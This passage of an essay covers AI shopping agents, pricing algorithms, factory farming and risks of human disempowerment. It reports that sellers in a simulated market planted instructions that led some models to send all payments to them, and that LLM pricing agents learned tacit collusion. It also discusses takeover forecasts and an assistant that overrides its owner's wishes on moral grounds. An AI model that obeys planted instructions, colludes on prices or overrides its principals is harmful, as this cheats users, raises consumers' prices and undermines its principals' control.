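Low bargaining costs don't give everyone a reason to take part. If the other 999 households pay the factory to stop, the last one gets quiet for free. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, Dixit and Olson (1997) argue that economists had neglected the decision whether to join the bargaining. In the noise example, 667 households could just cover the $2,000 if each paid its full $3. If more than 667 join, any one of them can leave and the rest will still want the deal. If exactly 667 join, the deal fails if anyone leaves, but each household gains less than a fifth of a cent from it, which isn't worth the 10 cents it costs to take part. So each household does better by staying out, and the noise continues.

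In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Paltseva and Ellingsen find that two parties who can contract freely reach an efficient outcome in their model, but that larger groups may provide too little of a shared good because some people deliberately stay out. Real people seem to be more cooperative. When Hong and Lim (2016) had people play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory, groups fell short of the best outcome but did better than the theory predicted, particularly the larger ones.

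Agents could discourage free riding with conditional contracts, as some crowdfunding sites do. If a contract to reduce noise takes effect only when all 1,000 households sign, a household that refuses won't get the quiet either. But a household that doesn't mind the noise could block the deal or demand money for signing.

Krier proposes a partial solution to such holdouts. Homeowners facing a developer could form a club, in which each privately states the lowest payment they would accept, and the club makes the developer a single offer. Members have no reason to exaggerate if their answers can't change the size of the payment. But suppose the developer will pay $1,000 to each of 100 homeowners, and 99 of them would accept $500 while one wants $5,000. Together they want $54,500, much less than the $100,000 available, but the deal fails because $1,000 isn't enough for the last owner. If the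 club paid that owner more, every member would have a reason to exaggerate.

Better software can't fully solve this problem. In 1990 George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed that, under fairly general conditions, when people alone know what a deal is worth to them, the chance of completing a worthwhile deal falls towards zero as more people gain the power to veto it. An agent that served its owner faithfully would exaggerate whenever that got its owner a better deal. Krier proposes charging people a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, which would discourage bluffing but also penalise people for being attached to their homes.

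According to *The AI Layoff Trap*, easier bargaining also wouldn't stop firms from automating more than is good for them as a group. A firm and its workers can't solve the problem by bargaining with each other, because the firm's layoffs mostly reduce other firms' sales, and an agreement among the firms wouldn't hold.

Governments deal with free riders and holdouts by outvoting them and binding everyone to the result. Agents might therefore be most useful for private deals between a few parties, and for telling governments how much a nuisance bothers the people who live with it.

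### How well agents have bargained so far

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market, mostly at Microsoft, in which agents shopped for invented customers. In its larger version, 100 customers wanted particular dishes from 300 Mexican restaurants, or particular services from 300 contractors. Each business had an agent of its own to answer questions and make offers. The gain to a customer from an order was

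U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is what a perfect order is worth (set at twice the average price of the items), and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If a customer's dishes cost $20 on average, a perfect order at $18 yields a gain of $22. An order at $15 from a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for yields a loss of $15.

Two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible result for customers when a perfect search tool gave agents the three best matches. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models still did better than a shopper who knew every menu and price but not which restaurants had outdoor seating.

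When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results shown to the agents from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. This counts against the idea that agents will automatically search more widely than people do.

Agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, taking it between 60% and 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, though it was about 4.5 times in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 hiring contractors. This habit is harmless when all the offers are alike, but sellers who knew about it would spend money on answering quickly instead of improving their food. Designers might fix it fairly easily, for example by making agents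 collect several offers before choosing.

Some restaurants in the simulation tried to cheat by using fake awards, invented reviews, or instructions in their descriptions for agents to choose them. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and some of the planted instructions led them to send all their payments to the restaurant that was cheating. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but sellers will also learn new tricks.

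In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents, with $100 each to spend, then bargained without further instructions and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

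Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, each roughly an eighth of the $20 average price. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

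Participants hardly seemed to notice the gap. They rated the fairness of deals by the two models almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This isn't strong evidence that people can't tell the difference, because a modest real preference for Opus could easily produce that split, as could chance. The participants were also volunteers from the company that made both models.

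The disadvantage of having a weaker agent may be smaller elsewhere. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in the 39 simulated negotiations that every pairing of models completed. A person with a weak agent may still do better than they would by bargaining alone. In the bargaining games of *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models achieved similar total gains.

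A more serious weakness is that agents may not walk away from bad deals. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulated markets in which sellers know better than buyers what the buyers need, as car mechanics do. Nearly all the agents took part, a higher share than in the same experiment with people. But some buyers' agents kept going back to sellers even when they would have earned more by staying out of the market. Competition protects buyers much less if they never leave. Rigid instructions can cause the opposite problem. In an example from *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), one agent offers a discount only after three refusals and the other leaves after two, so they miss a deal that both owners want.

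There is less evidence from ordinary commerce. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites research on live online shops in which sellers' AI assistants increased sales and reduced returns, which suggests that customers found products that suited them better. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that by November 2026, 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions. These figures could change quickly. Mousicos (2026) sees the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that people want agents to buy things for them, in *Agentic AI*.

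### Pricing algorithms

Sellers can use AI to bargain too. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some firms to respond to shopping agents by making prices harder to compare. Firms did the same when the internet let customers compare every shop, which is partly why shops largely did not converge on the single low price that many economists had expected.

Pricing software may also help competitors keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 at a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns $1,500 a day until its rival matches the price, and then both earn $600. Undercutting is very profitable if the rival takes a month to react, but when software reacts within minutes, undercutting gains almost nothing, so both stations keep the high price. With shopping agents, a price cut would attract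 more customers, but the advantage wouldn't last longer.

The best-known evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied the stations' profit margins. They had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals. Where two stations competed only with each other, margins rose by more than a quarter if both adopted the software, but didn't change if only one did. The increase took about a year to appear, which would fit software that gradually learned not to start price wars. There was no such increase at stations without local competitors.

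In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that simple learning programs learned to collude in a simulated market. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other retaliated, and then both gradually returned to high prices. Those programs needed long training, but Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that language models could do the same without such training. They told the models to pursue long-run profit and never mentioned collusion, yet pairs of GPT-4 agents soon charged more than competitive prices. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how far prices rose above that level. A shopkeeper using such an agent could therefore cause prices to rise without intending to or knowing it.

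American law has mostly dealt with the simpler case of competitors sharing software or data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, the company agreed to stop basing its recommendations on competitors' current private data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 restricts shared pricing algorithms that use competitors' data. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it gives customers little protection when separate programs learn to avoid competing.

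### Personalised prices

A seller that could estimate the most each customer would pay might charge each one a different price. The maker of a $50 medicine could then also sell it to a patient who would pay at most $30, perhaps charging $29, and might charge richer patients far more than $50. This could make markets more responsive, because production would reflect more people's preferences, but the maker would keep most of the benefit.

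In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised pricing on ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They estimated that it would raise profits by 19% compared with the best single price. More than 60% of customers would pay less, but customers as a group would lose because the others would pay so much more.

Customers' agents could resist by keeping their owners' budgets secret. That is difficult for an agent that has to describe what its owner wants, and impossible if the seller supplies the agent. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In December 2025 the grocery delivery company Instacart ended its price tests after Consumer Reports and other groups found that it charged shoppers different prices for the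 same goods. Instacart said it had varied the prices at random, without using personal data.

### Delegates in politics

Krier also imagines agents that learn their owners' political views and deliberate with millions of other agents between elections, so that governments would not have to guess what people want. No country has tried this. Researchers have tested a more modest system, the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024).

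British participants in small groups each wrote down their views on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system gave each member's predicted ranking equal weight and chose the statement that ranked highest overall. Members then criticised the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were less divided afterwards.

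The system can show what people would accept in more detail than a ballot can. But the participants had no power over policy, so the experiment couldn't show whether a government would respond. If rulers could ignore the public, a clearer account of its wishes might even help them see which groups they could safely disappoint.

### Who controls the agents, and what they bargain with

An agent can only make the economy more responsive to the person using it if it works for that person. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a shop or platform lends to its customers. A shop's agent has better access to the shop's stock and needs no setup, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the shop most. MIT IDE's *How AI agents for commerce could shape future markets* points out that a customer who is happy with a deal can't tell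 whether the agent had a reason to promote sponsored products.

Independent agents also need access to shops. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (October 2026) reported that retailers were divided about how much access to allow, and that Amazon blocked outside agents. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (November 2026) reported that Amazon was still blocking them. Retailers have some legitimate worries, including fraud and the cost of extra traffic. But if the largest shops admit only their own agents, comparing prices across shops could become harder than it is now. Requiring shops to admit agents on reasonable terms would probably help customers more than better models would. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that people's own agents could greatly reduce platforms' power over their users.

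People would also need agents about as good as those they bargain with. Krier expects agents to become so cheap that everyone can have an excellent one, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. He proposes vouchers for people who can't afford one in the meantime. The phone comparison fails if agents keep bargaining better with more computing power, because a landlord with a thousand flats has much more reason to pay for that power than each tenant has, and would win a little more in every negotiation. Agents can also burden people other than their users. Shahidi and colleagues cite evidence that AI help with writing gets more job seekers hired, but also that employers now struggle with floods of AI-written applications. Applicants may need an agent just to keep up with others who use one.

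Even if everyone has an equally good agent, bargaining gives more weight to the preferences of the rich. Suppose a company can put a truck depot in either of two districts with 1,000 households each, and needs the residents' consent. Households in the rich district want $400 each to accept it. Those in the poor district, who have more asthma but need the money, would accept $40. The company builds in the poor district and pays $40,000 instead of $400,000. Today it would probably build there anyway and pay the residents nothing, so the deal leaves them better off. But the low price reflects their need for money as well as how much they mind the trucks.

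Krier accepts that wealth would affect such bargains, and suggests that communities settle some questions by giving each person's agent an equal vote. Someone would have to decide which questions to settle by votes and which by money, and that decision could matter more than any individual bargain. The bargains would also depend on who holds which rights at the start. If the company could build without consent, the poor residents would have to pay it to go elsewhere, and the rich district could easily outbid them.

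If automation took away most people's wages, their agents would have little money to bargain with, but legal rights could still give people some influence. A household with a right to clean air could sell that right or refuse to, whether or not anyone needed its labour. Those rights would depend on a state to enforce them, and Krier acknowledges that a government can always break its promises because no higher authority can make it keep them. He hopes that public records of what people had bargained for would make it harder for rulers to take it away.

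## Harms to those whose preferences carry little weight

An AI agent can bargain only for someone who has money or legal rights to bargain with. Farm animals have neither, and they fare very badly in markets that serve shoppers well. An economy can therefore give people what they want and still do great harm. AI could increase or reduce this harm even if people kept all the influence they have now.

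### Animals on factory farms

Farmers and slaughterhouses killed 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, most of them chickens, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which draws on United Nations data. That is nearly eleven for every person alive. The total rose 1.85% in a year, about twice as fast as the human population. Official statistics record fish by weight, so counts of fish are less certain. Our World in Data's *Animal Welfare* gives a midpoint estimate of 77 billion farmed fish killed a year, while Animal Charity Evaluators' *Farmed Animals* gives 124 billion.

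About 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, and 99% of those in the United States, live on factory farms, according to Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023). The American figure is based on official criteria that require a farm to confine a large number of animals for at least 45 days a year. A medium-sized chicken operation has between 37,500 and 124,999 birds. The criteria do not include how much space each bird gets. The Sentience Institute, which produced both estimates, warns that the worldwide one depends heavily on a source with unclear methods. Even if the true share were half, factory farms would supply more than 40 billion land animals a year.

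Farmers depend completely on their animals, and this gives the animals a little protection. A 2025 review of research, summarised in the ASPCA's *Research and Surveys on Food & Farming Systems*, found clear economic incentives to keep animals healthy, and some benefit to producers from better indoor conditions. The ASPCA, an American animal protection charity, has no obvious reason to favour farmers. But a farmer gains nothing by preventing pain that doesn't slow growth or reduce egg-laying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people have been safer because economies need their work. Chickens are also indispensable to the farms that keep them, and their treatment shows that being useful protects a creature very little if it can't refuse or leave.

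### What people buy and what they vote for

In November 2018, 61% of California's voters chose to ban the sale of eggs from caged hens. In the same year, only about 14% of the eggs that Californians bought were cage-free. Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025), in *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, explain the difference by what a purchase and a vote can each achieve. Suppose a shopper would pay an amount λ to prevent the production of a dozen caged eggs, and cage-free eggs cost d more per dozen. If N other people buy caged eggs, she does best to

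- buy cage-free eggs if λ > d
- vote for a ban if λ(1 + N) > d

The average price difference in 2018 was $1.37 a dozen. A shopper who would pay only 5 cents to prevent the production of a dozen caged eggs therefore buys the caged ones. If 1,000 other people each buy a dozen too, a ban is worth about $50 to her but costs her $1.37. She is in the same position as the students who would rather live without TikTok but keep using it while others do.

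Vukina and colleagues compared 18,837 voting precincts and found a wider gap between votes and purchases where cage-free eggs cost more relative to caged ones. This fits their explanation, but a higher price would discourage purchases under almost any theory. Their model also implies that, in a state of forty million people, almost everyone who voted against the ban didn't care about hens. Some of those voters may have cared about hens but worried about what poorer families would pay for food.

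Other evidence points to ignorance. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) let people choose between real snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens, and then vote on a ban. About 80% of people switched, as Lusk reports in *Why don't we vote like we shop*. The experiment gave some support to the idea that shoppers mistakenly think they already buy cage-free eggs, and none to the explanation Vukina and colleagues prefer. But a vote in a laboratory affects far fewer hens than a vote in California, so the experiment may have understated that motive.

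People's stated opinions are an even less reliable guide. In several American surveys, about four in ten people said they would ban slaughterhouses, although hardly any Americans are vegetarian. When researchers presented arguments on both sides and asked people to explain their answers, support for a ban was 8% in one survey and 16% in another. An ASPCA poll found that 79% of Americans wanted their country to "catch up to" France and Germany by banning the killing of male chicks, but that wording encourages people to agree.

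The California vote is better evidence, because it changed the law and raised what people pay. By the counterfactual test, the egg market and the state both responded, but to different wishes of the same people. Hens fared much better under the vote than under the market. They still depended on voters happening to care about them, and most farm animals have no such law. Many American states exempt routine farm practices from their cruelty laws, according to the news site Sentient. Nebraska exempts "commonly followed practices" connected with slaughter, so a cruel slaughter method can become legal there once it is widely used.

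### How AI could change farming

Lewis Bollard, who directs grants for farm animal welfare, writes in *What could AI mean for animals?* that AI might help create cheaper and tastier meat substitutes, and that robots might look after the remaining animals well. He says AI might instead make factory-farmed meat even cheaper by removing the last limits on how badly farmers can treat animals.

Farmers already use AI to monitor animals' health and control barn temperatures, as Plant Based News reports in *AI Caught In 'Tug-Of-War' Between Animal Agriculture And Advocacy*. A system that detects illness early can spare animals pain and prevent mass culls. But disease is also one of the main limits on how tightly farmers pack animals, and the forum post *What AI could mean for animals* points out that early detection of bird flu could let producers keep birds even closer together. Similarly, one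 farmer might use better predictions of heat stress to keep pigs cooler, while another might use them to find out how far he can cut cooling before he starts losing money.

Lower costs also lead farms to keep more animals. Feed makes up 60–70% of the cost of raising pigs on many commercial farms, so software that reduces feed waste could make pork noticeably cheaper. If AI made each animal's life 5% less bad but lower prices led farms to keep 10% more animals, total suffering would rise by about 4.5%. The effect also depends on which meat becomes cheaper. If people switched from beef to chicken, farms would need many more animals to supply the same amount of meat, and chickens probably lead worse lives than cattle.

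The best hope for animals is that people stop wanting them as food. Cultivated meat, which producers grow from cells instead of raising animals, might make this possible. Estimates of whether AI will bring this about are only considered guesses. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* puts the chance that advanced AI leads to cultivated meat at 80%, and the chance that such products then make up most meat at 40%. Together these give a 32% chance that AI makes factory farms obsolete. The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had put the second figure at 70%, which gives 56% overall.

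The lower guess rests on a good argument. Robots and cheap equipment would cut the cost of both cultivated and ordinary meat. If a year's supply of either cost a few dollars, people would buy whichever they liked more, and the post cites a survey in which only 13% preferred cultivated meat. However, respondents answered before they could buy cultivated meat in an ordinary shop. Producers might also switch because factories that grow cells would have no bird flu and need no slaughterhouses.

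If AI made people much richer, they could instead give every hen a good life for a tiny fraction of their income. But in 2018, a Californian who ate 300 eggs a year, the state's average, could already have switched entirely to cage-free eggs for about $34 a year. Few shoppers did, although most voters were willing to make everyone pay for the change. Wealth alone would probably help farm animals less than laws that greater wealth makes easier to afford.

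### The economic alignment problem

Factory farms harm people as well as animals. The campaign group World Animal Protection estimates that factory farms cause around a quarter of human-caused water pollution and use an area of cropland the size of India. People who drink the polluted water may never buy the farms' meat, just as people living downwind of a steel mill may never buy its steel.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI would make many such harms worse. Their "economic alignment problem" is that an economy that doesn't serve human wellbeing and the environment is unlikely to produce AI that does. They blame the pursuit of endless GDP growth. Companies racing for profit have little reason to spend money on safety or on people who aren't customers, and more capable AI would help them pursue the same profits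 faster.

Some of the people affected live far from the customers. O'Neill and colleagues point to mining for computer hardware, discarded electronics and badly paid data labelling, much of it in poor countries, while a few companies in rich countries collect most of the proceeds. Voters in Ohio could keep a data centre out of their town, but they and the miners abroad can't vote in each other's countries.

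Workers' own wishes may count for little too. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that, by 2013 estimates, the jobs easiest to automate tended to be less satisfying. By 2023 estimates, which include language models, this pattern weakened or even reversed. Firms automate whatever saves them money, including work people would like to keep, such as teaching.

### When growth outruns efficiency

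AI might reduce pollution by making factories and power grids more efficient. O'Neill and colleagues say that over 80% of studies describe AI's effects on the environment as positive, but that most look only at particular uses of AI. The studies therefore tend to miss the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. Suppose better software halves the electricity needed to answer a question. Total electricity use falls by a quarter if people ask one and a half times as many questions, but rises by half if they ask three times as many.

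For a whole economy,

resource use = output × resources used per unit of output

so what matters is how fast each part changes. The table shows three invented cases.

| Yearly growth in output | Yearly fall in resources per unit | Yearly change in total use |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | −1% |
| 20% | 3% | +16% |
| 20% | 20% | −4% |

O'Neill and colleagues expect explosive growth to resemble the middle row. They are right that ordinary efficiency improvements couldn't keep up with such growth. But AI capable of producing it would also speed up research into clean energy and materials, which could move the economy towards the bottom row. The outcome depends partly on whether pollution has a price or a limit. Without either, firms would have more reason to raise output than to reduce pollution.

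Their argument about human extinction is weaker. They fear that a superintelligent AI trained on the idea of endless growth might treat people as raw material. But developers mostly train AI to do tasks that customers will pay for, not to maximise GDP. A modest goal could also be dangerous if the AI didn't care about people. For example, an AI system told to keep resource use within fixed limits could do so by reducing the number of people.

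### Remedies and the case for growth

The most direct remedy O'Neill and colleagues propose is a cap on resource use, such as a limit on data centres' energy consumption. An industry limited to 100 units of energy could double its output by doubling its efficiency, but it couldn't use more energy, so there would be no rebound. They also suggest Pigouvian taxes, which charge polluters for the damage they do. Firms can still choose how much to pollute at that price, so total pollution can rise if output grows fast enough.

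Other proposals would change what the economy is for. O'Neill and colleagues want AI developers to pursue "enough" instead of the maximum. Their guide is the Doughnut, a framework that sets a minimum for human needs such as health and education and a ceiling for environmental damage. They would turn the leading AI companies into non-profits or put them under public or international control, and favour AI tools that people direct over agents that act by themselves. To protect people who lose their jobs, they suggest taxes on wealth, shorter working hours and guaranteed work in fields such as care and environmental restoration.

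Defenders of growth reply that it has done more for human welfare than almost anything else. In 1990 more than a third of the world's people lived in extreme poverty, and about one child in eleven died before the age of five. Both rates have since fallen by more than half, and they fell most in Asian countries that grew fast. Growth also helped pay for cleaner technology. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper during the 2010s as factories mass-produced them. Between 1990 and 2022, Britain's greenhouse gas emissions fell by about half while its economy grew by nearly 80%, though the emissions figure leaves out those from making the goods it imports.

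O'Neill and colleagues can accept much of this. They belong to the post-growth movement, which objects to growth as a goal mainly in rich countries, where they think extra income adds little to wellbeing. They accept that AI could bring great advances in medicine. But they argue that cheap renewable energy hasn't ended fossil fuel use, because the remaining obstacles are political. Britain's record suggests that governments can overcome some of those obstacles without giving up growth.

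Caps and pollution taxes are the most convincing of these remedies, partly because governments can adopt them without settling the argument about growth. Sulphur dioxide emissions fell sharply under the American cap while the economy kept growing. Both poor and rich countries could use a cap. The wider programme would need voters to accept limits on their consumption, and a government that imposed those limits against their wishes would be less responsive to them, even if it left people healthier.

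O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that very advanced AI might have enough information about people's needs to replace prices in allocating many goods, with citizens choosing between plans by direct vote. This could help a patient who needs a medicine but can't pay for it. But citizens would still need a way to make whoever runs the system follow their votes.

### AI that does what its users want

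O'Neill and colleagues blame an economic system for the danger, but Matthew Barnett, who researches the economics of AI, thinks people's own desires could create a similar one. He expects that if developers learn to make AI do what its users intend, people will use it mostly to increase their own consumption. American households devoted only about 3.1% of their spending to gifts and charity in 2019, and people have not become selfless despite being many times richer than their ancestors. Aligned AI would mainly make people richer still, so he sees little reason to expect it to make them more generous. If he is right, abandoning GDP as a goal wouldn't be enough to help chickens, because shoppers would still want cheap chicken.

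Developers could try to build AI that serves all sentient beings instead of its owner. Barnett doubts that people would buy it, for the same reason that employers don't hire workers who intend to work for somebody else. He expects aligned AI to obey the law and ordinary moral norms, but these permit factory farming.

One answer is that a household whose spending grew a thousandfold might eventually have everything it wanted for itself and give the rest away. But Trammell points out that some rich people never run out of uses for capital, and Barnett sees no clear sign that people's wants have a limit. Even if people gave the same share as before, they would give far more in total. Suppose a household becomes ten times richer and still gives away 3%. If the harm it causes also grows tenfold, its giving repairs no larger a share of that harm than before. If the harm grows more slowly, as it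 might with food, giving 3% repairs a larger share.

Barnett's evidence also comes from spending, where people act more selfishly than when they vote. Californians who bought eggs from caged hens but voted to ban such eggs would seem not to care about the hens if we looked only at their spending. Taxpayers also fund aid to foreigners who will never vote in their elections. His argument is therefore stronger for markets than for governments, and an AI system that advised people on how to vote might serve different wishes from one that did their shopping.

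The way developers train AI supports part of Barnett's prediction. A company can ask people to rate a model's poems or check whether its code works, but it can't easily collect ratings of whether a model has made society more just. It also earns more from better poems and code. Developers do teach models to refuse some harmful requests, but a model that refuses to help with a crime can still design a cheaper factory farm, because following instructions doesn't lead it to object to a practice that its user and the law both accept.

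Training AI on society's moral values would not fully prevent these harms, because those values may be wrong. An AI system trained on the values of medieval Europe would have helped to persecute gay people. If AI made today's values harder to change, it could preserve mistakes that later generations would otherwise correct. A company could instead give its AI moral aims that go beyond its users' wishes. For example, an assistant that refused to order eggs from caged hens would help hens but be less responsive to its owner. This approach would also give the company great influence over what people could do, and another company might choose worse aims.

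### AI systems that might have interests of their own

An economy that serves people well might still harm AI systems. No one knows whether any AI system can have good or bad experiences. A language model's descriptions of its feelings are weak evidence, because it learned from text in which people described theirs. Part of the reason for thinking that animals feel pain is that they share an evolutionary history with humans, and AI systems do not.

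If some future AI systems could suffer, their position would resemble that of farm animals. They would do valuable work but have no money or votes, and companies could run enormous numbers of them. Barnett considers a case in which the capacity to suffer makes AI more productive or cheaper to train. Firms would then profit from creating AI that can suffer, and customers would have to pay more to avoid it, as they do for cage-free eggs. But suffering might have no commercial use, and preventing it could then cost very little.

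Governments could also do harm by giving rights to AI systems that feel nothing. People might then find it harder to shut down dangerous ones, and the systems might acquire property that nobody could enjoy. Laws could protect AI systems from cruel treatment without letting them own property or vote, as animal cruelty laws do for dogs. Such protection would not reduce people's share of influence, whereas giving the systems purchasing power would.

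### Where responsiveness and harm part ways

An economy that responded less to human preferences could, by accident, be better for farm animals. If most people lost their purchasing power, they would buy less meat, and the rich could not eat enough to make up the difference. But those people would be much worse off, and anyone who wanted to protect animals or reduce pollution would have less power to do so. AI systems whose goals gave no weight to animals would also have no reason to spare them if the land were useful for something else.

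Making the economy more responsive to human preferences could also harm animals. People in poor countries generally eat less meat than people in rich ones, and many would buy more if they could afford it. An economy that gave everyone equal purchasing power would be far fairer to people than today's, but it would probably put more animals on factory farms at first.

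## How to judge and act while the outcome is uncertain

No modern economy has stopped needing its people's work, so nobody can count how often such a change ends badly. People judge the risk mostly by reasoning through chains of assumptions or by asking experts for probabilities.

### Multiplying assumptions

Kulveit uses a short calculation to argue against economists' models of full automation. If a model needs ten assumptions, such as secure property rights, and each is 60% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model would be a guide only to futures in which they all do.

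Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the assumptions are independent, meaning that whether one holds doesn't affect how likely the others are. Assumptions about AI and society are probably correlated, so that if one holds, the others are more likely to hold too. Suppose people keep firm control of AI in half of all possible futures, and each assumption is 90% likely to hold there but only 30% likely in the other half. Each is still 60% likely overall, but all ten hold together in 17% of futures. Dependence can also make a model less likely to be right. Kulveit notes that some economists assume both that firms can copy AI workers freely and that people will keep good jobs because AI workers will be busy with more valuable work. The second assumption fails if another copy is always available.

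The calculation also treats every failed assumption as reversing the model's conclusion, but many failures would only change the size of the predicted effect. If each failure had a one-in-four chance of reversing the conclusion, the conclusion would survive all ten assumptions 35% of the time. Some failures might strengthen it. For example, Trammell and Patel assume secure property rights when they predict that most people will lose purchasing power, but rulers who seized everything could leave most people with even less.

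The six claims in Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment also form a chain. The table shows the same calculation for both arguments.

| If each step is 60% likely and... | Ten assumptions | Six claims |
|---|---|---|
| the steps are independent | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| the steps share a cause, as above | 17% | 27% |
| the steps are independent, but only one failure in four matters | 35% | 53% |

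The six claims are closely linked because the same machines would make both workers and taxpayers less necessary. The argument doesn't need all of them, though, since households could lose their wages even if AI were no better than people at pursuing harmful profits. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions the first claim, that institutions now broadly serve people, and argues that the whole framework depends on institutions being aligned enough for people to correct them. If they aren't, people have less influence to lose but also weaker means of resisting further losses.

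Anyone can make an opponent's forecast look very unlikely by dividing it into more steps. To correct for this, we can estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have already happened, then multiply those probabilities. A low probability for one side's forecast isn't evidence for the other's. If the first row of the table were right, about 95% of possible futures would match neither argument.

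### What the probability estimates measure

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson gave only a relative estimate. He thought everyone losing power despite aligned AI was about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the chance of those other outcomes were 30%, for example, he would put the chance of everyone losing power this way at about 3%. He had spent a couple of days on the question and described his notes as very rough.

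David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the 2025 paper, was much more pessimistic in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, putting the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, so the estimate covers sudden AI takeovers as well as gradual losses. He thinks people will most likely lose some influence gradually, and then either they will fail to align a more powerful system or a faster takeover will interrupt the process.

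Duvenaud's estimate also includes futures full of intelligent beings that have outcompeted humanity. He said his figure would be only 5–10% if he thought such a future was good. Most of his estimate therefore depends on his values, and someone who shared all his predictions but not his values could give a number a tenth as large. He and Davidson may disagree less than it appears from their figures, because Davidson would count many of Duvenaud's bad futures as the result of misaligned AI.

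The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of exceptional accuracy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that asked about an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the next survey, which asked about benefits. The table gives the median expert's answers. "Slow" means that AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and "rapid" means that it matches or surpasses the best people at most mental and physical work.

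| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 | 95 |

The experts expected life satisfaction to stay almost flat in both cases. In an earlier survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 57.5% of experts but only 42% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years.

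None of these questions measured people's influence over the economy. People could live to 95 in an economy that did not respond to their preferences, and that would not be a catastrophe as defined for the 10% estimate. The panel's question about authoritarian government came closer to measuring influence. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if progress is rapid.

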